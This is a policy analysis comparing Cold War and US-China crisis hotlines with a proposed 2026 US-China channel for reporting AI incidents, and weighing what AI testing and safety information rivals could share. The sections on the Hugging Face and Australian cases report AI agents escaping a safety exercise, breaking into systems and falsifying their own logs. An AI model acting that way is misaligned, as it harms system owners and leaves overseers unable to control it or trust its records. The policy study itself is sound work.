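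On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin also used the line to warn that the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Miller recounts that Johnson then ordered US warships closer to the Syrian coast. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and Johnson's replies were reassuring. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed to the ceasefire.

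Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiating. Messages arrived within minutes of being sent, but governments still worked at their usual pace. Kosygin's message of 6 June left Moscow about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had agreed on its contents. That evening, Johnson approved a message at 7:45 p.m., his operators sent it at 8:23 and it arrived at 8:28, according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Ordinary diplomacy could also fall behind. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer met an American official over lunch to find out how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had already settled the matter.

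A working line doesn't guarantee that leaders will use it, or use it to calm things down. Neither side sent a hotline message during the three weeks of rising tension before the war. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, used the line to "keep up the pressure" on the Soviet leaders, as he wrote in his memoirs. President Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The other side still received and read these messages.

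### From a line to a duty to report

Eight years after the first agreement, the two governments listed events that they would tell each other about. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, requires notice of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon;
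- unidentified objects that missile warning systems detect;
- signs of interference with those warning systems or their communications;
- planned missile launches that will go beyond a country's own territory in the other's direction.

Governments must report any of the first three immediately if it could create a risk of nuclear war, and must give notice of launches in advance. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline. The country whose weapon is involved in an incident must also try at once to make the weapon harmless. The agreement has no inspectors, and each government judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report. Even so, an official who sees an unexplained object on radar no longer has to decide whether contacting the other side would look weak.

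The next agreement dealt with ships and aircraft. After several collisions and dangerously close flights between their forces, the United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Smith writes in the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because the talks were practical and stayed out of political view. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 prohibits simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, aerobatics over its ships, and dropping hazardous objects near them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also generally requires three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reporting of incidents through naval attachés, and an annual review.

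Officers could use the yearly meeting to complain about particular encounters. The meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports a session in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented one in 2020.

By the mid-1980s, some American analysts thought that a link between leaders was too narrow. One of them, William Ury, proposed a joint crisis centre in 1985. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Miller describes staff who worked around the clock, exchanged information routinely and could contact each other without involving a head of state. The centres came to handle the notifications required by arms control agreements. These agreements specify what each type of notice must contain, so staff could send most of them in fixed formats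 instead of composing a diplomatic letter each time. On the American side, a State Department official runs the centre with a senior military officer as deputy, so both the State and Defense departments see the messages.

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to cyber incidents. A cyberattack is harder to report than a missile launch, because its victim may not know who carried it out and the attacker may want to keep it secret. In the best-known message on the subject, President Barack Obama told President Vladimir Putin in October 2016 not to use hackers to disrupt the US election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this warning as a use of the 1963 line. The line did not give Putin any new reason to heed the warning.

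### The American lines to Beijing

American officials considered a hotline with China in March 1971, before Kissinger's first secret visit to Beijing. Miller quotes a White House staff paper predicting that the Chinese could "easily accept" one without attaching political conditions. The two countries did not agree on a line between their leaders until 1998.

The US-China hotline failed in its first two serious tests. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists unanswered American calls after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. Michael Green, a White House staffer in 2001, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin after the collision. That number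 rests on Green's memory alone, but the failure to get through fits other American accounts.

A defence line followed in 2008. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon crisis* (2023), an Associated Press story, explains that one side requests a call or videoconference between senior officials and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though it can answer sooner. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, remembers that when the Americans called, "it just rang". The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

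In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused the call, and this time its Defence Ministry gave a reason, saying that the United States had violated international norms and had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The two militaries also hold regular talks on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which they signed in January 1998. Like the US-Soviet naval reviews, these talks are meant to deal with dangerous encounters before they become political crises. But China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

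The meetings were still taking place at the end of 2026. US and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi held their summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026) reports that the officers reviewed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft and agreed on topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese navy called the Shanghai talks "candid, practical and constructive", according to Arab News (2026). The talks took place when relations were good, so they don't show whether the meetings would survive another dispute over Taiwan.

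### Why American calls go unanswered

One explanation is that the two countries lack the procedures that Washington and Moscow developed. The defence line allows two days for an answer, and the officers who staff it have no authority to discuss a crisis. David Sedney, the American official who negotiated it, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, they said they would check with their leaders, and nothing happened. Chinese leaders decide such matters slowly and collectively, so two generals have little room to improvise on the telephone. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, adds that Chinese officers don't want to be blamed for a mistake or carry bad news to their superiors.

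The other explanation is that China fears answering would encourage more American patrols near its coast. Each patrol by American ships or aircraft risks a collision, which gives the United States a reason to patrol less. If a phone call could reliably settle a collision, that reason would weaken and the United States might patrol more. Green thinks Chinese commanders reason this way and want the Americans to stay "anxious and nervous".

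This argument is less persuasive for the US-Soviet case, because the two navies shadowed each other and both could lose ships. Patrols in the western Pacific are much more one-sided. An analyst in Beijing could therefore accept that the Cold War hotline was useful and still see an American request for one as an attempt to make American patrols less risky.

The published evidence for this view is mostly second-hand, from American officials and unnamed Chinese sources, who told reporters after the balloon incident that hotlines help normalise increasingly brazen American behaviour. On-the-record Chinese statements tend to favour communication. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told Global Times that improving hotlines and military dialogue would help safeguard regional peace. Xi called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" at the three-way summit in November 2026. These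 statements are consistent with the 2023 refusal, because the Defence Ministry objected to the circumstances of that call, not to having a hotline.

Neither explanation fits the whole record. Procedures alone don't explain why Wei didn't return Austin's call, since the 48-hour rule allowed an immediate answer. A wish to keep patrols risky might explain the silences of 2001 and 2009, which both followed American surveillance near China. But it does not explain the silence in 1999, after American aircraft bombed an embassy in Europe, or in 2023, when the aircraft that strayed was Chinese. It also fits poorly with the naval talks, since China has accepted safety rules that make patrols less dangerous.

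The simplest explanation for those cases is that Chinese leaders refuse contact to show anger. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told US senators in 2023 that China opened and closed channels to signal its pleasure or displeasure. His account fits both the suspension after Pelosi's visit and the return to talks when relations improved. The other two explanations still matter, because a government that sees little benefit in a line loses little by ignoring it, and weak procedures make it easy to ignore.

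### What the answered lines had in common

The clearest difference is that a leader could send a message on the Moscow line without the other agreeing to talk. Johnson's text printed out in Moscow and Kosygin's officials had to take it to him, so he would know what it said even if he did not reply. Austin had to ask for a conversation, and Wei could refuse without learning what Austin wanted to say. A written warning about AI would be harder to keep from the people who need it if the receiving office's only duty were to pass it on.

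Permanent staff with authority to exchange technical facts are almost as important. The risk reduction centres could handle a missile launch notice without either president having to speak. Chinese staff on the US-China defence line referred anything of substance to their superiors, so even simple factual questions had to wait for a political decision.

Routine messages on a hotline help only if they resemble the messages sent in a crisis. The Chinese side of the defence hotline answered tests, which showed that the equipment worked but not that anyone would discuss an accident. The centres in Washington and Moscow regularly exchanged real military information, so an urgent notice would be a more serious version of their staff's usual work.

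When rivals agree on a list of events they must report, a failure to report is easier to recognise. Under the 1971 agreement, a government that failed to report an unexplained missile warning would break a specific promise. The 48-hour rule on the US-China defence line covers only when to respond to a request, so each side still decides which events deserve a call.

Whether soldiers or civilians run the line matters less. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends civilian agencies because China has repeatedly cut military contacts in political disputes. But navies negotiated the 1972 agreement and kept meeting under it for decades, and the leaders' non-military line to Beijing failed in 1999 and 2001.

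Design alone probably doesn't explain the difference. American and Soviet leaders had come close to nuclear war before they built their line, and both sides believed they needed it. Green told The Christian Science Monitor that something on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis might be needed before China and the United States have lines that both sides answer.

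## A channel for reporting AI incidents

The AI incident channel would give the United States a third crisis line to Beijing, after the ones for presidents and defence officials. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set it up but have published no rules for it. Nobody outside the talks knows how serious an event must be before one government tells the other. Neither country has a law that clearly requires an AI company to report that its system has done damage abroad.

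### What the governments have settled

Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that Bessent called it an American proposal for the summit to consider. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world."

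Four people who knew the plan described something much smaller to the news outlet Politico, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制 知情人士曝：其實就是貝森特與何立峰熱線*. They said it was simply a direct line between Bessent and He, with no formal body of experts behind it, and one dismissed the grand name as nonsense. They were describing a proposal that China had not yet publicly accepted, so the presidents may have agreed to something larger, but nothing published since then shows that they did.

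By mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. They have also published no message format and no deadline for sending or answering messages. The Shenzhen summit doesn't seem to have changed this. Bessent didn't mention the channel when he described the summit's results on 20 November, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published four days later, gives no new details about it.

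Officials have not described the channel's scope consistently. The September proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, while the fact sheet refers to "SI incidents" of any size. In November Bessent spoke of serious incidents, which EconoTimes takes to mean those involving the sender's own models. Tom's Hardware describes a wider system that would cover a rogue AI anywhere. The difference could matter if American analysts found an agent of unknown origin spreading through servers in Southeast Asia. Under EconoTimes's interpretation, they might have no reason to warn China, because they would not know whose model it was.

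One advantage of a line between two senior politicians is that both can reach their presidents quickly. But neither can interpret a server log, and their working hours don't overlap because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. The line would also depend on both men keeping their jobs. Triolo thinks the channel needs technical staff, and he told VOA that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He could still handle the few incidents that need a political decision.

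### From the developer to the other government

For an American warning to Beijing to work, a company has to notice that something is wrong and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide that the event is serious enough to justify a message and send it, and someone in China has to believe the message and act on it. A Chinese warning to Washington depends on the same steps in reverse, and in either direction a delay at one step holds up the rest.

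**Detection.** A law can require a company to monitor its agents and keep records, but it can't guarantee that the company will notice an escape. Even a careful developer may be misled by its records, as the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case show. The victim may notice first but not know whose agent it is.

**Reporting to the developer's own government.** Triolo thinks both countries need to start here, and each already has some reporting rules.

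In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The Act defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California can choose whether to pass reports to the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

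Congress has not imposed a general reporting duty on AI developers. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was still asking how many more warnings lawmakers needed before regulating the industry. The Trump administration may not want a duty that serves an international arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

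Chinese rules require faster reporting, but they were written for ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Under Cyberspace Administration measures that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious network incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it. It is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report that its own agent had broken into a hospital's network in Ohio, since the measures mainly cover harm to networks in China.

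Both systems are therefore more likely to capture harm at home than harm that a domestic company's agent does abroad, even though harm abroad is the main reason for having a channel.

A government official then has to compare the report with the agreed threshold and decide what to release. A US president doesn't need a new law to warn a foreign government. But under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees can face prosecution for disclosing a company's confidential information without legal authority, so officials may hesitate to pass on technical details. Chinese officials work under the State Secrets Law, which China widened in 2024, and may need permission from several offices. Both governments could save time by deciding in advance which facts a duty officer may send without asking for permission.

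A first alert could be short, because the receiver mainly needs to know when the event began, what kind of system is involved, which networks it has reached, whether it is still running and how sure the sender is. The sender can make corrections later. The two sides could agree on a form for these alerts, as the American and Soviet risk reduction centres did for missile launches.

The receiver first has to be sure that an alert is real. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, so a phone call between two politicians is easier to fake than a message that uses codes exchanged beforehand. The equipment also needs to be separate from ordinary office networks, because an escaped AI agent might already be inside them.

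After that, the receiving government would check its own systems and warn whoever is at risk. American agencies can order federal civilian departments to disconnect a machine or install a patch, but for the most part they can only advise private companies. Chinese regulators have more power over network operators. Neither government has publicly promised to do anything with an alert. The most useful promise would probably be just to confirm receipt and tell the sender what effects the receiver can see, since the sender may have lost track of its own system.

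### Where to set the threshold

The analysts VOA interviewed suggested different triggers. Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Officials could apply this test before anyone knows how much damage the agent has done. But it would cover many incidents, most of them trivial, because agents that browse the web and write code will sometimes access systems they shouldn't.

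Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, like the hospital shutdown in his example. A threshold like this would produce few alerts, and officials would take each one seriously, but most would arrive late. By the time a hospital closes, the affected government knows that something has happened but not whether it was an attack, so a prompt message explaining that it was an accident could still prevent retaliation.

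Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that both countries' leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Governments would find interference with nuclear command the hardest incident to report, because they would be admitting that their systems were vulnerable to it.

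An attack by a third party would be easier to report, because neither government would be at fault. 聯合新聞網's *通報機制 貝森特、何立峰建AI熱線* lists runaway agents, biological weapons and cyberattacks by non-state actors among the subjects that the Shenzhen talks might cover. But it would be difficult to prove who was responsible. If American officials blamed a criminal gang for an attack on a Chinese port, their Chinese counterparts would want to know how they knew, and answering might reveal intelligence sources.

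The table applies each trigger to the two best-known incidents of 2026, using the limited facts that are public.

| Trigger | Hugging Face, July | Australian health portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Yes, from the first break-in | No, because Australia is a third country |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Unclear; it depends on what the agent did with the data |
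| Threat to nuclear command or similar systems (Sisson) | No | No |
| Attack by a third party | No, but officials could not have ruled it out at first | No, but officials could not have ruled it out at first |

One system could combine the triggers that the three analysts suggest. Technical staff could exchange notices about unauthorised access every week or so and pass only cases of serious harm to ministers, while anything involving nuclear command would go straight to the presidents. This would require far more than a direct phone line between two politicians, but it would give the staff regular practice with real cases.

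### Nine days in July

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

US officials would have had little to report through a US-China channel in the first few days. On 13 July they could not have told China where the agents came from, because even OpenAI had not worked it out. By 16 July they could have sent a short notice saying that unidentified agents had broken into a platform where Chinese developers also publish models, and advising users to check their files. But Hugging Face announced the attack that day, so the notice would have added only an official assurance that the US government was not responsible and was looking into it.

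A useful message to China first became possible on 20 July. It would have said that the agents belonged to an American company, that they had escaped from a safety exercise and that no government had ordered the attack. But China might have had to wait, because California's 15-day reporting limit, counted from 20 July, ran until 4 August. OpenAI might also have argued that the law did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the agents were taking part in an exercise. A company can always call Washington sooner, but a channel that relies on voluntary reports will be least reliable for the most embarrassing incidents.

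If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Chinese investigators would have had nine days, from 11 to 20 July, to form their own theory about an attack by hundreds of coordinated programs, and an American cyber unit would have been an obvious suspect. An alert system alone would not have shortened those nine days, because the Americans had nothing to report, but a question from Beijing might have. If Chinese officials had been able to ask on 12 July whether any American laboratory had lost control of some of its agents, Washington could have asked the few companies capable of running so many, and OpenAI might have checked its own exercise sooner.

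This is a good reason to design the channel for enquiries as well as warnings. Bessent has described it as a way for each side to alert the other, which assumes that the country responsible for an incident finds out about it first.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Australian incident is less well documented. An OpenAI agent apparently reached a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government apparently learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

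The most important missing date is when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it found out in early September, it reported the breach quickly, and the fault was in its monitoring. If it knew in June, it reported too late. A 15-day limit like California's would then have run out on 3 July, more than two months before the Australian government heard anything, although the California law would not have required anyone to tell Australia. A channel between governments can't fix either problem, because it can only carry information that a government already has.

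The US-China channel would have carried this warning only if the two governments had agreed to tell each other about incidents in third countries. But the case illustrates what could happen between rivals. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have found the breach in July and taken it for espionage, and an American message on day 84 would then have sounded like an excuse.

The same message would have been much more convincing in June. A government that reports an intrusion before the victim notices it gives up the chance to keep it secret, which a spy would be unlikely to do. Once the victim has found the intrusion, the sender gives up very little by explaining it, so the explanation proves little. An alert therefore loses value quickly, even if it is entirely true.

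### Objections to the channel

聯合新聞網 cites a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who thinks it is hard at present to build more than a symbolic channel, because the two sides don't trust each other. Most of the practical objections to the channel also stem from this distrust. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying US models by training their own on the US models' answers, and Chinese officials suspect that American safety rules are meant to lock in the US lead.

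False alarms are the most common problem. If American staff reported every misbehaving agent, their Chinese colleagues would soon stop reading carefully. More seriously, a mistaken warning about a military network could frighten the receiver into putting forces on alert. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement accepted some of this risk by requiring each side to report unidentified objects. Alerts about AI could state how certain the sender is, and staff could withdraw them later. Frequent contact would also help, because people who exchange minor notices every week learn what a normal one looks like. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

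An alert may also be taken as an admission of fault. A company that reports its own agent could face lawsuits, and its government could face demands for compensation. The two governments could agree that sending an alert does not admit blame, and national laws could protect what companies report, as California already does by exempting incident reports from its public records law. Neither step would remove the political embarrassment. The better argument for reporting is that silence is also risky, because agents leave traces and the victim may identify the source anyway. This argument is weaker when a company believes nobody will find out.

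Secrecy is a harder problem because the details that make an alert useful are often the ones a rival would like to have. To stop an agent moving through hospital networks, defenders need to know which software flaw it is using. If the flaw is still unpatched, the government receiving the alert could use it in its own attacks. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message could describe an attack's effects and locations but not its methods. The technical details could follow once a patch exists. In a fast-moving attack, those details would often arrive too late, so in the worst cases officials would have to choose between protecting a secret and protecting foreign hospitals.

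The most troubling objection is that a government could attack deliberately and then use the channel to call it an accident. But any foreign ministry can already blame a malfunction without a channel. A formal alert would at least commit the sender to details such as which system escaped, when the incident began and when it would end. If the sender said the agent was under control and the attacks continued, the receiver would have reason to disbelieve it. The receiver would not have to lower its defences in the meantime.

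This reply works better for long incidents than for short ones. An attack that does its damage in ten minutes leaves no later behaviour to check, and the only detailed evidence of intent may be in the sender's own logs. China would have to trust American logs, or the United States Chinese ones, and the Hugging Face case shows that an agent can falsify its logs without its developer's knowledge. A government could then send a false account without knowing it, and the receiver would find it very hard to tell the mistake from a lie.

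## Sharing information about model testing and safety

Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. How much each side could safely disclose depends on the kind of information.

Neither government has said which tests it would discuss. When a reporter asked Trump on 19 November what minimal guardrails he wanted, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz.

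MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with three dangers: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Each government would explain how it tests for these dangers before a model's release and what it does about the problems it finds. This would include its red teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under this approach, neither side's decision to adopt a test would depend on a promise from the other to do the same.

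### What each kind of information gives away

"Best practices" could mean test methods, test results, incident reports, safety techniques or security practices. Before sharing any of these, a government would want to know whether doing so could make the rival's models more capable, expose weaknesses in its own models, or help an attacker.

Many test methods are harmless to share, such as rules for scoring answers consistently. Elicitation techniques, which testers use to get a model's best performance, are more sensitive. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. Revealing a new technique of this kind may help a rival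 improve its models. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

Test results show how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than US models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. This finding could help the developer fix the problem in its next version, but also help a terrorist choose which model to download.

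The Chinese government would gain more than the US government from exchanging test results, because its testers have less access to the other country's models. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download and study them without permission. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing office, did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published its findings. Chinese testers can't download Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to it.

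Incident reports, unlike urgent alerts, are detailed accounts written after the event. A good report explains which safeguard failed and why, so that other developers can avoid the same mistake. Attackers can also use that explanation until the developer fixes the flaw, so the two governments could start by sharing reports on old incidents whose causes developers have already fixed.

Safety techniques often make a model more useful as well as safer. For example, developers train a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. This training reduces harmful answers and improves the model's performance, so a rival that learned a better version of the technique might catch up faster. A program that monitors an AI agent and stops it when it breaks a rule adds less to the agent's abilities, but people who know how the monitor works have a better chance of evading it.

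Security practices include measures that stop thieves from copying a laboratory's model weights. Describing these measures in full would help thieves, but sharing general standards need not. Countries have agreed on international encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. A harder problem is that each government may want its rival's laboratories to keep out criminals but not that government's own spies. Its intelligence agencies would then have a reason to oppose sharing any effective security advice.

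| Information | Could it raise the rival's capabilities? | Could it expose the sender's weaknesses? | Could it help an attacker? | Easiest part to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes, if they include elicitation techniques | A little, by showing what the sender doesn't test | Yes, if they test for weapons or cyber skills | Scoring rules; tests for false or biased answers |
| Test results | Only indirectly, by showing what to improve | Yes | Yes, by identifying the model with the weakest safeguards | Results for models that anyone can download |
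| Incident reports | Usually not | Yes | Yes, until the developer fixes the flaw | Old cases with known remedies |
| Safety techniques | Often | Sometimes | Yes, if they reveal how to evade a safeguard | Techniques already in print |
| Security practices | Not directly | Yes, if they describe a particular laboratory | Yes, if they describe a particular laboratory | General standards |

Every row contains both harmless and dangerous material, so a promise to share "test methods" would settle little until experts had reviewed each one.

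### The areas that look easier

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly at universities and think tanks, ask which kinds of joint technical work on AI safety would carry the least risk for two rivals. They consider four risks: cooperation could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information about other national technologies, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. For example, the rival could plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in software that both sides use.

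One paper compares four areas of work on these risks. It rates verification research and writing shared protocols as less challenging than building shared infrastructure and developing evaluations, but it doesn't advise against the latter two.

Verification researchers look for ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Such checks can confirm a particular claim without teaching the inspector how to build a better model. The paper compares them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft observe their territory using cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. The paper recognises that developing the checks is riskier than this comparison suggests. Inspectors in a data centre might notice how its security works, and a dishonest partner might build a way to fake compliance into the checks. Publishing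 the software and paying outsiders to find faults in it would make such cheating harder.

Shared protocols are written rules for doing safety work. Two countries could agree on what a company's safety plan should contain, which incidents it should report, or how well it should protect its weights. Because the rules mostly record what both sides already know, neither has to reveal a secret or give the other access to its models. The main danger is that governments and companies could push for rules that favour their own products, as they have often done with technical standards.

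Infrastructure for safety research includes computers and software. Two countries that share computers could also use them to make models more capable, and one country could tamper with the equipment. Simple testing software carries less risk. Evaluation work is considered harder because it may involve elicitation techniques or secrets about weapons, and a joint test may require access to the model itself. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased answers would avoid most of these problems.

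Bessent's phrase is broad enough that his proposed exchange could fall into either the easier or the harder group. Officials would be close to writing a protocol if they described how an American company decides that a model is ready for release, but they would be sharing an evaluation method if they demonstrated how to extract information about pathogens from a model.

The ranking rests on argument and examples, not measurements. It compares the risks of each kind of cooperation but not the benefits, so the safest area might also be the least useful. The paper doesn't claim to list every risk or every possible area. None of its authors works at a Chinese institution, so it can't show how Chinese officials would rank the same areas. Fewer people worried that testing a model's hacking skills could help a rival when the paper came out in April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos.

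*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which Siddiqui published a month later with different co-authors, partly covers the Chinese side. It compares more than 40 policy and company documents from both countries in the original languages and finds overlapping concerns about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. Negotiators can learn from it which subjects both sides already write about, but not what either would be willing to disclose.

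### Locks for nuclear warheads

The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War over permissive action links, locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. American engineers developed them around 1960, when the United States kept lightly guarded nuclear bombs on allied bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with members of Congress and was alarmed to find a single American soldier guarding aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

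American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States could share the basic designs because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapon. It is uncertain how much this affected Soviet practice, since the Soviet Union developed its own controls.

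By the 1990s the locks on nuclear weapons were much more complicated. Designers had built them deep into the warhead, so that tampering with the lock would disable the weapon. An American expert could not have explained a modern lock without explaining part of the warhead. When China sought American help with such locks that decade, the Clinton administration declined. American and Chinese laboratories did work together for a time on protecting nuclear materials, but those contacts broke down in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

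After the attacks of September 2001, US officials feared that extremists could seize a Pakistani warhead. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, including with helicopters and night-vision goggles. But the administration withheld the locks, partly because of legal limits on nuclear assistance. Pakistani officials also worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Agnew thought the refusal was wrong and told the newspaper that the United States should help any country that acquired nuclear weapons to get such locks.

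Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares American decisions of this kind in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that countries need more than a common interest in preventing accidents, and that the outcome depends heavily on how complex the technology is. A country can pass on a simple device by explaining the principle, but a complex one requires experts from both countries to work together closely, because much of what they know is hard to write down. Working closely makes them more likely to reveal secrets, so they need to trust each other already. American and Russian scientists had this trust in the 1990s, when they cooperated on warhead safety, but American and Chinese scientists had much less.

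Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are only a few of them and they differ in other ways. In 1962 the Americans had just come close to nuclear war with the country they wanted to help. They had no comparable crisis with China in the 1990s. Pakistan was not a rival like the Soviet Union, and US law did not treat its arsenal as legitimate. Politics might therefore explain some of what Ding attributes to complexity.

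If he is right, the form of AI testing advice matters a lot. An official could explain the principle "retest the model after training it to stop refusing" in a sentence, much as McNaughton explained the lock. A joint session in which specialists extract a model's knowledge of pathogens would be more like opening up a modern warhead. The history also suggests that delay can make safety techniques harder to share. American officials could describe the early locks in public, but by the time China asked, engineers had made the locks part of the weapon. The same may happen to some AI safety techniques as developers build them more deeply into their models.

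### Contacts between scientists and between official testers

Scientists have kept in touch far more than governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that US and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though most of these papers still have no foreign co-author.

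The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University have held an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to prepare the 2024 Geneva meeting. The dialogue continued after the official talks stopped, and in 2026 Brookings published a report on how both countries might understand the risks from non-state actors.

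The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries, who publish joint statements. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they called for research into verification and for agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. Officials could use the statements as drafts because people on both sides have already accepted the wording.

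Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer opportunities to talk directly. Some also worry that joining a technical discussion could make it harder for them to travel later. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, and creating a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, what each side expects of tests before release, and how companies release their models.

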